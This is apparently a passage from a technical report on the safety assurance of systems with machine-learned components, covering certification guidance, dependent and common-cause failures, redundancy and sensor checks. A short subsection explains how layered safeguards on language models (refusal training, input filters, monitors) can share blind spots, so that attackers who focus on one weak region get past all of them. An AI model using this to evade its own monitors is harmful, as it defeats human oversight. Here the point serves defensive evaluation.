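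ISO 21448 also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, by the user or by other people on the road. ISO's examples are a driver who stops paying attention while a driver-assistance system is on, and one who thinks a function is active when it is off. The standard excludes deliberate alterations to the system, actions that clearly violate its intended use, and cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

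These exclusions depend on intent, but a detector receives only an image. A worker who carelessly leaves a parcel strap hanging over a delivery vehicle's lens has arguably misused the vehicle in a foreseeable way. A vandal who puts tape over the same part of the lens has tampered with it. The two images could be nearly identical, yet only the strap would clearly fall under ISO 21448. If separate teams handle safety and security, the combination of tape and low sun may appear on neither team's list.

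### A method for finding triggering conditions

ISO 21448 lists scenario factors to start from, but the list is not exhaustive. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to extend such a list using data from four lidar sensors on a car roof. A neural network processed the data, and the researchers studied the objects it missed.

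They began with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which conditions affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each condition. In the diagram, the perception network was more likely to miss an object if another object hid it, it lay partly outside the sensors' view, or there were reflections. Weather acted indirectly, through the state of the road and the light. The researchers used 80 per cent of the data to estimate the probabilities, including a separate miss rate for each combination of the three direct causes.

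They then searched the other 20 per cent for scenes that the diagram explained badly. They counted an outcome as surprising if it was among the rarest 5 per cent according to the training data, and flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its data points were surprising. Two experts looked at the flagged scenes and suggested what the diagram had left out. If adding a suggestion to the diagram reduced the number of flagged scenes, that was evidence for the suggestion.

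In the analysis of missed objects, the experts could suggest a new condition in 33 scenes but found nothing in another 29. Their suggestions included traffic density, the size of vehicles and cars carried on a trailer. The researchers had suitable labels for three of the suggestions and tested those:

| Condition added | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 24.5% fewer | Accepted |
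| Motorway or urban road | 4.2% fewer | Inconclusive |
| Whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | 29.0% more | Rejected |

The second result was inconclusive because the data included 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads. Traffic density also helped explain when one object hid another, reducing the flagged scenes in that analysis by 49.5 per cent. Dense traffic may therefore make objects both harder to detect and more likely to be hidden. An engineer who treated these two conditions as independent would underestimate how often they occur together.

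The method found a plausible condition that the experts had first left out. As Adee and colleagues acknowledge, this did not show that the list was complete. The method can flag only what the car recorded and test only what somebody has labelled. The researchers had no labels for cars on trailers, so they could not test that suggestion. Dense traffic might also be a proxy for a third factor that nobody has identified.

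### What current guidance requires

Regulators and standards bodies have focused on how developers should build a learned component and what evidence they should produce, but have mostly left the choice of failure combinations to the company seeking approval.

The main European text for aviation is *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the current version, Issue 02, to March 2024 and lists a third issue in the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027.

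*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the concept paper requires applicants to show that the model performs well on new data, tolerates small disturbances, and meets its targets under all foreseeable conditions. Applicants define the performance measures themselves, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no list of combinations that would settle what is foreseeable. EASA limits the possible harm by initially refusing learned components at assurance levels A and B, the two highest in aviation, which apply to the most safety-critical functions.

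EASA has started to turn this guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02, so the new rules will probably also leave the choice of combinations to applicants.

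An international committee is writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The usual safety assessment of the whole aircraft system stays largely the same, so applicants would still identify failure combinations with fault trees and the existing rules on failures. The committee is handling attacks separately. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a report on information security with a target date of December 2026.

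The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on testing the finished model. The agency instead works through individual applications. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to write requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Here too, the applicant decides which input changes to consider.

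ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in cars and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from its function, its input space and analyses of how it could go wrong, then link each requirement to the data. The developer therefore chooses which failure combinations the component must be robust to.

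In their worked example, a module that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain must lose less than 1 per cent of its accuracy under GPS errors of 5 metres, moderate camera noise, and light to moderate bad weather. The requirement does not specify whether the three occur one at a time or all at once, so a tester could run three separate tests and pass a module that fails when rain and camera noise occur together.

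The National Academies' 2025 report, whose recommendations have no regulatory force, describes a promising approach in which designers divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, including any attacks the system must withstand. They then set an accuracy target for each learned component, weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. Because the designers write the catalogue, they choose which failure combinations it covers. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. But teams with similar training could agree because they have all overlooked the same thing.

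### The dispute over numerical targets

Engineers disagree about whether a learned component should have a numerical failure target. Pai raised the question on a system safety mailing list in August 2023 (*Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*). The question was "already controversial" among the people drafting ARP6983, and it divided them the same way an older argument about conventional software had.

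Aviation standards rely on the development process to control software mistakes, so they don't assign software a failure probability. EASA's draft concept paper accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position on software.

Burton argues that assurance for machine learning will need statistical arguments about failure rates, because the models are statistical and engineers can often describe the models' surroundings only probabilistically. If a system has a numerical safety target, its engineers also need such arguments to work out how accurate the model must be to meet it.

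Pai's 2025 paper shows how to work this out for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Failing to warn the pilots would have a minor effect, so the limit for the whole alerting function is one in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier fault tree gave the learned component a share of this limit, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it detects the sign in at least six, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more.

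If each image has the same probability of a miss, q, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The failure probability equals the target when q is about 0.124. Pai limits q to 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. So a model that misses one sign in ten could be good enough, because the system does not depend on any single image.

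The images are not independent, however. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, so a model that misses the sign once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the model misses a tenth of the signs in all 12 images and detects the others in every image. It then meets the limit of 0.1 per image, but its failure probability is also 0.1, which is 500 times the target.

Pai accepts that the images are correlated but replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must still test the finished system on real, correlated sequences. This defence is reasonable, provided they test against the target for the whole sequence. The per-image limit is a useful design goal, but meeting it does not show that the system is safe.

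The example also leaves out every failure combination. Pai assumes that the camera is working and steady, that nothing nearby resembles the sign, and that nobody has tampered with the images. Pai leaves robustness for future work, which would assign part of the permitted error to failures on abnormal inputs.

A further objection is that learned components make too many errors for critical systems. The National Academies note that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image classification test, while critical systems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, since the first rate is per image and the second is normally per hour. But a model with one-fiftieth as many errors would still misclassify one image in 1,000. The rest of the system would have to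 close the remaining gap, as the vote over 12 images does in Pai's example.

Numerical targets can also be mismatched if engineers overlook the units. Abbaspour and colleagues' example module must be at least 99 per cent accurate and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five results per second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors in that time, so the accuracy target adds nothing to the limit on false classifications.

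The National Academies object to relying on average accuracy, because a model can meet an average target while doing badly in rare conditions. They want accuracy verified throughout the operating domain, with stricter targets for scenarios where errors would do more harm. Good results on clear days could then no longer make up for a detector's failures in fog, but this approach requires much more testing. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, engineers would need about 15,000 independent trials without a failure. The same assurance for each of the 190 possible pairs of the delivery vehicle's twenty faults would require nearly three million trials.

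## When should several failures be counted as one?

Engineers can multiply the probabilities of two failures only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that one is no more likely when the other has happened. Under the FAA's single-failure rule, failures count as one until whoever claims they are independent proves it, so a manufacturer can't count a second flight computer as a backup until it has ruled out a shared cause of failure.

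The default matters because double failures are usually too rare for testing to show whether the failures are independent. Suppose two parts each fail on one flight in 1,000. If they are independent, they will fail together once in a million flights. If they also share a cause that disables both once in 100,000 flights, double failures will be about eleven times as common. But 20,000 test flights would probably include no double failure in either case. So if engineers can assume independence until someone disproves it, they will nearly always keep that assumption.

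The FAA asks manufacturers to look for events that could disable two redundant channels, two systems that do similar jobs, or a system together with its safeguard. Its examples include local fires, leaking fluids, a lost power supply, maintenance mistakes and the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems. On the delivery vehicle, a monitor meant to stop the vehicle when the main computer freezes would be useless if it ran on that computer.

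### Common-cause, common-mode and cascading failures

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, distinguish three kinds of dependent failure:

- In a *common-cause failure*, one shared cause makes several parts fail, either at once or over a period. Frost might cover the delivery vehicle's camera lens and also jam the moving parts of its lidar.
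- A *common-mode failure* is a common-cause failure in which all the parts fail in the same way, as when frost covers two cameras and both send white images.
- In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one part makes others fail. A short circuit in the lidar might drain the battery until the computer shuts down.

Writers on software often use "common-mode" more loosely, for any event that makes supposedly independent copies fail together.

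The remedies differ, since a fuse could stop the short circuit from spreading but wouldn't protect against frost. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand distinguishes two elements of a common-cause failure. The *root cause* explains why one part failed, and the *coupling factor* explains why several did. In an example from Hauge and colleagues, the root cause is sand flowing through a pipe, and the coupling factor is that the pipe has two similar valves. Engineers could fit a sand filter or use two different kinds of valve.

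Rausand describes looking for coupling factors as looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location. However, Hauge and colleagues warn that adding variety may lead technicians to make more mistakes, because those who look after many types of device become less familiar with each one.

A shared cause can make parts fail at different times. If a room full of gas detectors becomes damp, the detectors may fail weeks apart, but several could still be out of action when gas leaks.

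Analysts can add a known shared cause to the fault tree as its own event. On one installation, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. Investigators found that all of them drew power from one hydraulic unit, which staff had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues would ideally include that unit explicitly in the calculation, instead of treating the slow closures as an unexplained common-cause failure of the valves.

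### The beta-factor model

Nobody can list every shared cause, so analysts usually cover the remainder with the *beta-factor model*. It splits a part's failure rate, λ, into an independent rate and a shared rate, and defines β as the shared fraction:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared)

β = λ(shared) / λ

Suppose the delivery vehicle has two identical lidars, either of which is enough to find a pedestrian, and each is out of action one-thousandth of the time. If they failed independently, both would be out one-millionth of the time. Now suppose β is 10 per cent and shared failures last as long as the others. Writing Q for the 0.001, we get:

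P(both out) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008 ≈ 0.0001

This is about 100 times the figure for independent failures, and the shared term accounts for more than 99 per cent of it. Making each lidar ten times as reliable would reduce the chance of losing both by a factor of 100 if failures were independent, but only by a factor of ten if β stayed at 10 per cent.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on β. The international standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions for estimating β. The checklist gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for equipment such as valves, and between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic units that connect them.

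Hauge and colleagues compared such assumptions with some 12,000 maintenance records from six installations. They reviewed the records with the installations' staff and picked out dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught. They then worked out which of these failures had a shared cause and proposed new values of β.

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Failures in shared events | Earlier β | Proposed β |
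|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The proposed values of β are at least twice the earlier ones, so earlier calculations for redundant equipment were probably too optimistic. The new values are still rough, because some installations recorded no shared failures for a given type of equipment while others recorded many. The study also counted shared failures among parts that did not back each other up, which could make β too high for parts that do.

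The way analysts count also makes a large difference to β. Level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, had 54 of these failures. Forty-one occurred separately, and the other 13 came from three shared events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 per cent. Counting each shared event as disabling only two transmitters gives 6/47, or 13 per cent. A third formula, which requires a guess about how many transmitters were exposed together, gives 18 per cent.

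Those three events also show why the model works less well for more than two channels. In its basic form, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every part in the group, so it assigns zero probability to an event that disables only two out of nine. If the delivery vehicle had a third lidar, the estimated probability of losing all three would still be about 0.0001. The estimated failure probability would also be almost the same for a design that needs two working lidars out of three as for one that needs only one.

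Other models allow a shared cause to disable some parts but not others. Lagos and Ávila (2026) use several of these in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*. In the *binomial failure rate* model, shocks arrive at random, and each shock disables each part with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, a shock will disable all three lidars one time in eight, but it will disable at least two of them half the time. The design that needs only one lidar is then clearly better. *Marshall–Olkin* models can also give each group of parts its own shocks, but they have more parameters to estimate, and the available records are barely enough to estimate β.

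Rausand points out that lowering β, the fraction of failures that are shared, without also lowering the total failure rate overstates the independent rate. Suppose each lidar fails 100 times per million hours, with 10 of those failures shared, and engineers then eliminate half of the shared causes. The shared rate falls to 5 and the independent rate stays at 90. But an analyst who changes β from 10 to 5 per cent and leaves the total at 100 will calculate an independent rate of 95, as if the improvement had made independent failures more common.

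### Shared software faults

Two identical lidars can differ in wear, temperature or small manufacturing flaws, but two copies of a program have no such differences. If both copies receive the same input, they will fail together every time, so β is 100 per cent.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes several cases in which redundant computers failed together. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for the software to store, and the active unit shut down, as its designers had intended. The backup had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. In June 2020, as an Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei, all three of its primary flight-control computers failed almost simultaneously. The pilots lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic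 brakes. They braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case of this failure.

The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells the agency's staff how to review digital reactor controls for failures caused by a shared design mistake. The mistake is hidden in every redundant division of a safety system and stays harmless until some plant condition triggers it in all of them. Since 1993 the agency has placed such failures outside the design basis. Applicants must still analyse them, but may use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones the design basis would require. This is more lenient than the FAA definition, under which failures that share a cause count as a single failure and are subject to the full rule.

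The NRC policy has four points:

1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough layers of defence, and enough variety among them. The assessment should be as thorough as the system's importance to risk demands.
2. The applicant must analyse each assumed shared failure with realistic methods, estimates of risk, or both.
3. The applicant must show that each one can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it contributes little to risk. If a shared failure matters and other measures are not shown to be adequate, the plant needs a different means of doing the job.
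4. The control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions that would be unlikely to fail from the same cause. The applicant can propose an alternative that is equally safe.

Shared failures can also make equipment operate when it should not. The NRC notes that operators may take longer to sort out the situation if emergency cooling starts only partially while a false signal shows a full start than if it does not start at all. Reviewers combine the loss of a safety function with an accident, because that is when the plant needs the function. They treat an unwanted operation as the start of an event and do not add a second accident.

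An applicant can drop a shared failure from the analysis in several ways. One is diversity within the system. Each version must be able to do the job alone, and the versions must not share power supplies, memory, communications or engineering tools whose failure could make them fail together. Another is testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program and every change between operating modes. This is feasible for simple devices but not for a learned component that reads images, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible values. Its developers would have to rely on diversity, some other technical argument, or limiting the consequences of the failure.

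### Programs written by different teams

*N-version programming* is one way to obtain diversity. Several teams write programs to the same requirements, the programs run in parallel, and a voter compares their answers. If the teams made unrelated mistakes, a majority would rarely be wrong.

In an early experiment summarised by Ashmore and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program to the same requirements. After each program had passed a set of acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on many more. Several programs had faults in common, more than would be expected if faults were independent.

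This could happen without the students copying from each other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in a 1985 mathematical model. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. We can think of θ(x) as the difficulty of x. For one team, the average probability of failure is E[θ], the mean of θ over all inputs.

Now take two teams that work entirely separately. On a particular input, the probability that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because neither team influences the other. Averaging over the inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so:

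P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The probability that two separate teams fail on the same input is the product of their individual failure probabilities, as independence predicts, plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so when some inputs are harder than others, the teams will fail together more often than the product alone suggests.

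Suppose two programs can fail only on the same tenth of inputs, and each independently fails on 10 per cent of those. Each program then fails on 1 per cent of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, the joint failure rate would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, which is ten times as high.

Better programs can widen this gap. If testing shrinks the difficult region from a tenth of the inputs to a hundredth, each program fails a tenth as often, on 0.1 per cent of inputs. Joint failures also fall by a factor of ten, to 0.01 per cent, but they would fall by a factor of a hundred if the programs failed independently. A 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla found a related pattern in more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Ashmore and colleagues report that the benefit of running several versions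 shrank as the individual versions became more reliable.

The model assumes that both teams come from the same pool and find the same inputs hard. If two teams use different methods, each has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and joint failures would then be rarer than under independence. The website study gave some support for deliberately using different methods, since programs in different languages tended to contain different mistakes. For instance, programmers were more likely to write a certain kind of loop incorrectly in C than in Pascal.

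Using diverse versions of a program can be worthwhile even if their failures aren't fully independent. In one experiment with a naval command system of about 8,000 lines of code, the program checked each result and switched to an alternative version if the check failed. This dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 per cent. But adding versions won't correct a mistake in the requirements they all follow. Ashmore and colleagues add that, according to the main standard for aviation software, the degree of difference between versions usually can't be measured, so developers normally use diversity as extra protection on top of their other work.

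Students wrote Knight and Leveson's programs and hobbyists wrote the website's, and both groups' mistakes may differ from those that survive professional development. Who wrote the programs affects the size of the variance, but not the Eckhardt and Lee result itself.

### Do different models make the same errors?

The same reasoning applies to learned components. The hypothetical pedestrian detector in the previous section missed 0.275 per cent of pedestrians on average in town A, but 10 per cent in fog, which accounted for 1 per cent of the images. Suppose the developers add a second detector with the same miss rates, and the two err independently within each kind of weather.

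- If we multiply the averages, both detectors miss a pedestrian about 8 times per million images.
- If we multiply within each kind of weather and then add up the results, both miss a pedestrian about 117 times per million.

Fog accounts for about 85 per cent of these joint misses. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because some foggy images are harder than others, which adds further variance.

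Developers could introduce other similarities. Training examples act as a learned component's specification, so two detectors trained on the same images resemble two teams that follow the same requirements. If the people who labelled the images overlooked pedestrians behind glass, both detectors will learn to overlook them. If developers adapt both detectors from one *pretrained* model, meaning one already trained on a large general collection of data, both may inherit its blind spots. A shared architecture, meaning the same internal layout, could make both weak on small or distant people. Engineers would call each of these similarities a coupling factor, and a developer who claims that the detectors fail independently would have to address all of them.

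*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how far errors coincide in a two-stage system. The first stage classified network traffic as normal or as a type of attack, and the second identified the variant of the attack. At each stage a language model produced a set of possible answers, and the stage failed if the set did not contain the correct one. Li used six openly available language models and two collections of network traffic.

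The failures of the two stages had an average correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always coincide. The correlation ranged from about zero for one kind of attack in one collection to 0.58 for another kind in the other.

To find out why failures at the two stages were correlated, Li compared stages that used the same model, stages that used different models, and results paired from unrelated inputs. The correlation appeared to come from traffic that was hard at both stages, whichever models handled it. Using the same model twice did not account for it. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation and suggests that buying a second model from another developer may not make failures much more independent. The evidence is limited because the two stages did different jobs, and because the comparison does not separate traffic that is hard in itself from traffic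 that the training data covered badly. Developers could fix poor coverage with different data.

Li also found that a careless design can produce misleading correlations. If the first stage's answer determines which options the second may choose from, a wrong answer at the first stage guarantees a wrong one at the second. The measured correlation is then close to 1, although the models share no weakness. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and the remedy is to change the connection between the stages.

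Car makers have a strong incentive to assume that failures are independent, because it greatly reduces the testing they need to do. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In the paper's simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. After an adjustment for the small sample, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors will miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. To reach that estimate by testing the whole car, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

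Less testing is needed only if the sensors are assumed to fail independently. Suppose road spray defeats two of the sensors together in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the calculated one, but 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of including no such failure. To be 95 per cent confident that joint failures are as rare as calculated, engineers relying on random encounters alone would need about 270,000 without a joint failure. Werling and colleagues call their example a first analysis, based on the different ways camera, lidar and radar work, and their framework has a later step for dependent performance. Engineers can reduce the testing needed for that step by deliberately testing in spray, fog and low sun, where they expect joint failures.

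### Several safety measures on one AI system

Developers of language models often combine several safety measures. They may train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs, and have a monitor check its answers. They hope that each measure will catch requests that got past the one before, making the combination much safer than any single measure.

How much safer three layers are than one depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose each layer misses 5 per cent of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, all three layers fail on 0.05³ of the requests, or one in 8,000. But suppose all the misses fall in a tenth of the requests, perhaps those in a rarely used language, and each layer independently misses half of these. Each layer still misses 5 per cent overall, but all three now fail on 0.1 × 0.5³ of the requests, or one in 80. An attacker who sent only requests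 from that tenth would get through one time in eight.

Developers have reason to expect some overlap. They may build the filter and the monitor from the same pretrained model as the system they protect, and train all three on the same known attacks. All three also depend on recognising harm in text, so a disguise that works on one may work on the others. Stacking is still useful, since one in 80 is four times better than one in 20. But a developer cannot learn which of these figures applies by testing each layer separately, and has to send the same requests to every layer and count how often they all fail.

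A measure that works on a different principle from the first should share fewer weaknesses with it. For example, a system with no access to a customer database cannot leak it, however well someone disguises the request. The NRC similarly prefers a second means of protection that is unlikely to be affected by the failure of the first.

Li proves that, with three or more layers, the overlap between every pair does not determine the risk of the whole system, so testing pairs is not enough either. For example, three layers might each fail half the time, with every pair failing together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. Those same pair results are consistent with all three failing together an eighth of the time, a quarter of the time or never.

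### When correlated errors help

Correlation between failures is harmful when a system has spare parts, because the system fails only if all of them fail. Correlation helps in a *chain*, where every stage has to work, because two errors that fall on the same input spoil one result instead of two. Li proves that, for the same individual error rates, positive dependence makes a chain less likely to fail and a redundant system more likely to fail.

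The table shows the effect for two components that each fail on 5 per cent of inputs.

| Correlation between failures | Redundant pair fails (both components fail) | Chain fails (at least one component fails) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.30 makes the redundant pair almost seven times as likely to fail, but it reduces the chain's failures by only about 15 per cent. Both failure rates change by about 1.4 percentage points, but the pair starts from a much lower rate.

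Whether or not the errors are dependent, a chain's failure probability is at most the sum of its stages' error rates, which here is 10 per cent. To claim a lower figure, engineers need evidence of how often the errors overlap. When Li checked both stages together on a large enough sample, the upper bound was 13.7 per cent lower than the simple sum, but with too small a sample it was higher. With only separate guarantees for each stage and a bound on how often their errors overlap, the improvement averaged 0.6 per cent.

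Two components can be redundant for one kind of failure, while for another kind, a failure in either is enough to make the system fail. Suppose the delivery vehicle brakes whenever either of two detectors reports a pedestrian. It misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do, so correlated misses are dangerous. But it stops needlessly if either detector raises a false alarm, so correlated false alarms mean fewer needless stops. An engineer who assumed complete correlation for both kinds of failure, to be cautious, would overestimate the missed pedestrians and underestimate the needless stops.

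## How should a specification treat inputs that are wrong but plausible?

Redundant sensors protect a vehicle only if the system can tell when one of them is wrong. A sensor that stops sending data is easy to detect, but it is much harder to detect a fault when the delivery vehicle's lidar keeps sending well-formed measurements that place every object half a metre to the left of its true position. Each of these measurements is a *plausible wrong input*, one that is false but passes the checks meant to catch bad data.

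A missing signal shows which part has failed. If the lidar places a person on the kerb and the camera places the same person in the road, one of them must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which.

Sometimes wrong inputs agree closely enough that comparing them doesn't reveal a fault. The ISO 26262 vocabulary describes a system that compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and then switches to a safe state. If both sensors fail but their readings differ by less than 5 °C, the system detects no fault, however far both readings are from the true temperature.

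ISO classes this as a common-mode failure and notes that how similar two failures must be to count as one depends on the context. When a circuit compares the outputs of two processors at every cycle, an error goes undetected only if both processors make exactly the same mistake. The temperature sensors only have to be wrong by roughly the same amount, so comparing sensors is a weaker check than comparing duplicate digital components.

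### What each check can catch

Engineers usually combine several checks, each designed for a particular kind of fault.

| Check | Fault it catches | Fault that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An impossible value | A wrong value within the normal range |
| Rate of change | A sudden jump | Slow drift, or a frozen value |
| Comparison of two sensors | One sensor that departs from the other | A small difference, or two sensors wrong in the same way |
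| Majority vote of three | One sensor that departs from the other two | Two sensors wrong in the same way |
| Estimate from other physics | A reading that contradicts the estimate | An error smaller than the estimate's own |

Comparison checks normally have a time limit as well as a size limit, because healthy sensors can briefly differ. The Boeing 737-800, for example, compares left and right measurements of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* reports that an alert appears when the two sensors differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds. A 9° error in one sensor could therefore last indefinitely without an alert, as could a 40° error that disappears every nine seconds.

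Faults do stay below such limits in practice. AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018* quotes investigators who found damaged gears inside a 737's angle-of-attack sensor. They thought the difference between the two sides' readings had probably been too small to trigger an alert on earlier flights and had then grown.

An estimate from other physics can expose sensors that are wrong together. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, compared three ways of checking the angle on an Airbus A320. Each produces a *residual*, the difference between a measured quantity and an estimate of it, which should stay near zero while the sensor works:

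- One estimate comes from the aircraft's motion relative to the ground, which its accelerometers and gyroscopes supply. It leaves out the wind, so a gust can look like a sensor fault.
- Another works backwards from the lift that the wings must be producing. It is only as good as the aerodynamic model behind it, which the researchers fitted to more than 360 flight manoeuvres.
- The third concerns how fast the angle should be changing, given the aircraft's rotation and acceleration. In steady cruise the true angle hardly changes, so a frozen sensor would pass this check until the aircraft manoeuvred.

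Raab and Fezans ran the checks on recorded flights with healthy sensors to find out what might cause false alarms. During one rapid pitching manoeuvre, the angle at the sensor differed by about 1° from the angle at the accelerometers because they sit in different parts of the aircraft. Engineers who forgot to correct for this difference could mistake it for a fault. Because the flights contained no sensor faults, they can't be used to estimate what share of real faults the checks would catch.

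### Byzantine faults

A *Byzantine fault* makes a part send different information to different recipients. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors. In a vehicle, a weak electrical signal could cause such a fault if one computer read it as 1 and another as 0.

Three computers are not enough to withstand one such fault. Suppose computer A reports to B and C whether the road is clear, and B and C then exchange what they received. If A is faulty, it might send "clear" to B and "blocked" to C. B then has "clear" from A and a report from C that A sent "blocked". B would have the same two messages if A were healthy and C were faulty, and in that case B should accept "clear". Since B can't distinguish the two cases, it must accept "clear" in both. By the same argument, C must accept "blocked", so two healthy computers act on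 different information.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each get three versions of A's message and take the majority. If A is faulty, the other three correctly relay what they received, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same answer. If one of the recipients is faulty, each working recipient still has two correct versions out of three.

In general, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires 3f + 1 participants. Tolerating any two faults would therefore require seven channels, as a contributor called PJ2 calculated in a post that infrequentflyer789 (2010) quoted on PPRuNe, an internet forum for pilots. If every computer is guaranteed to receive the same readings, 2f + 1 sensors are enough for a majority vote, or five for two faults. Digital signatures can also reduce the number of computers needed, because they stop a faulty computer from altering messages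 it passes on.

The formula guarantees that the healthy computers agree, but not that the value they agree on is correct. If two of three sensors freeze at the same value, any number of healthy computers can agree on the wrong angle.

### Perpignan: two frozen sensors outvoted a working one

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by France's air accident investigators, explains that the crew were checking the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease. One check required slowing the aircraft until the flight computers acted to prevent a stall.

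According to the extracts from the BEA's final report in Albright (2016), workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of the three. The water froze during the cruise and jammed those sensors at 4.2° and 3.8°. Both were normal values for cruising flight, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

The stall protection depended on the measured angle, which no longer changed. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the captain pulled the stick all the way back and waited for the protection to activate, but it never did. The third sensor still worked and set off the separate stall warning, but the crew lost control during the recovery. They were at about 3,000 feet, though the Airbus manual specified 14,000 feet for this check.

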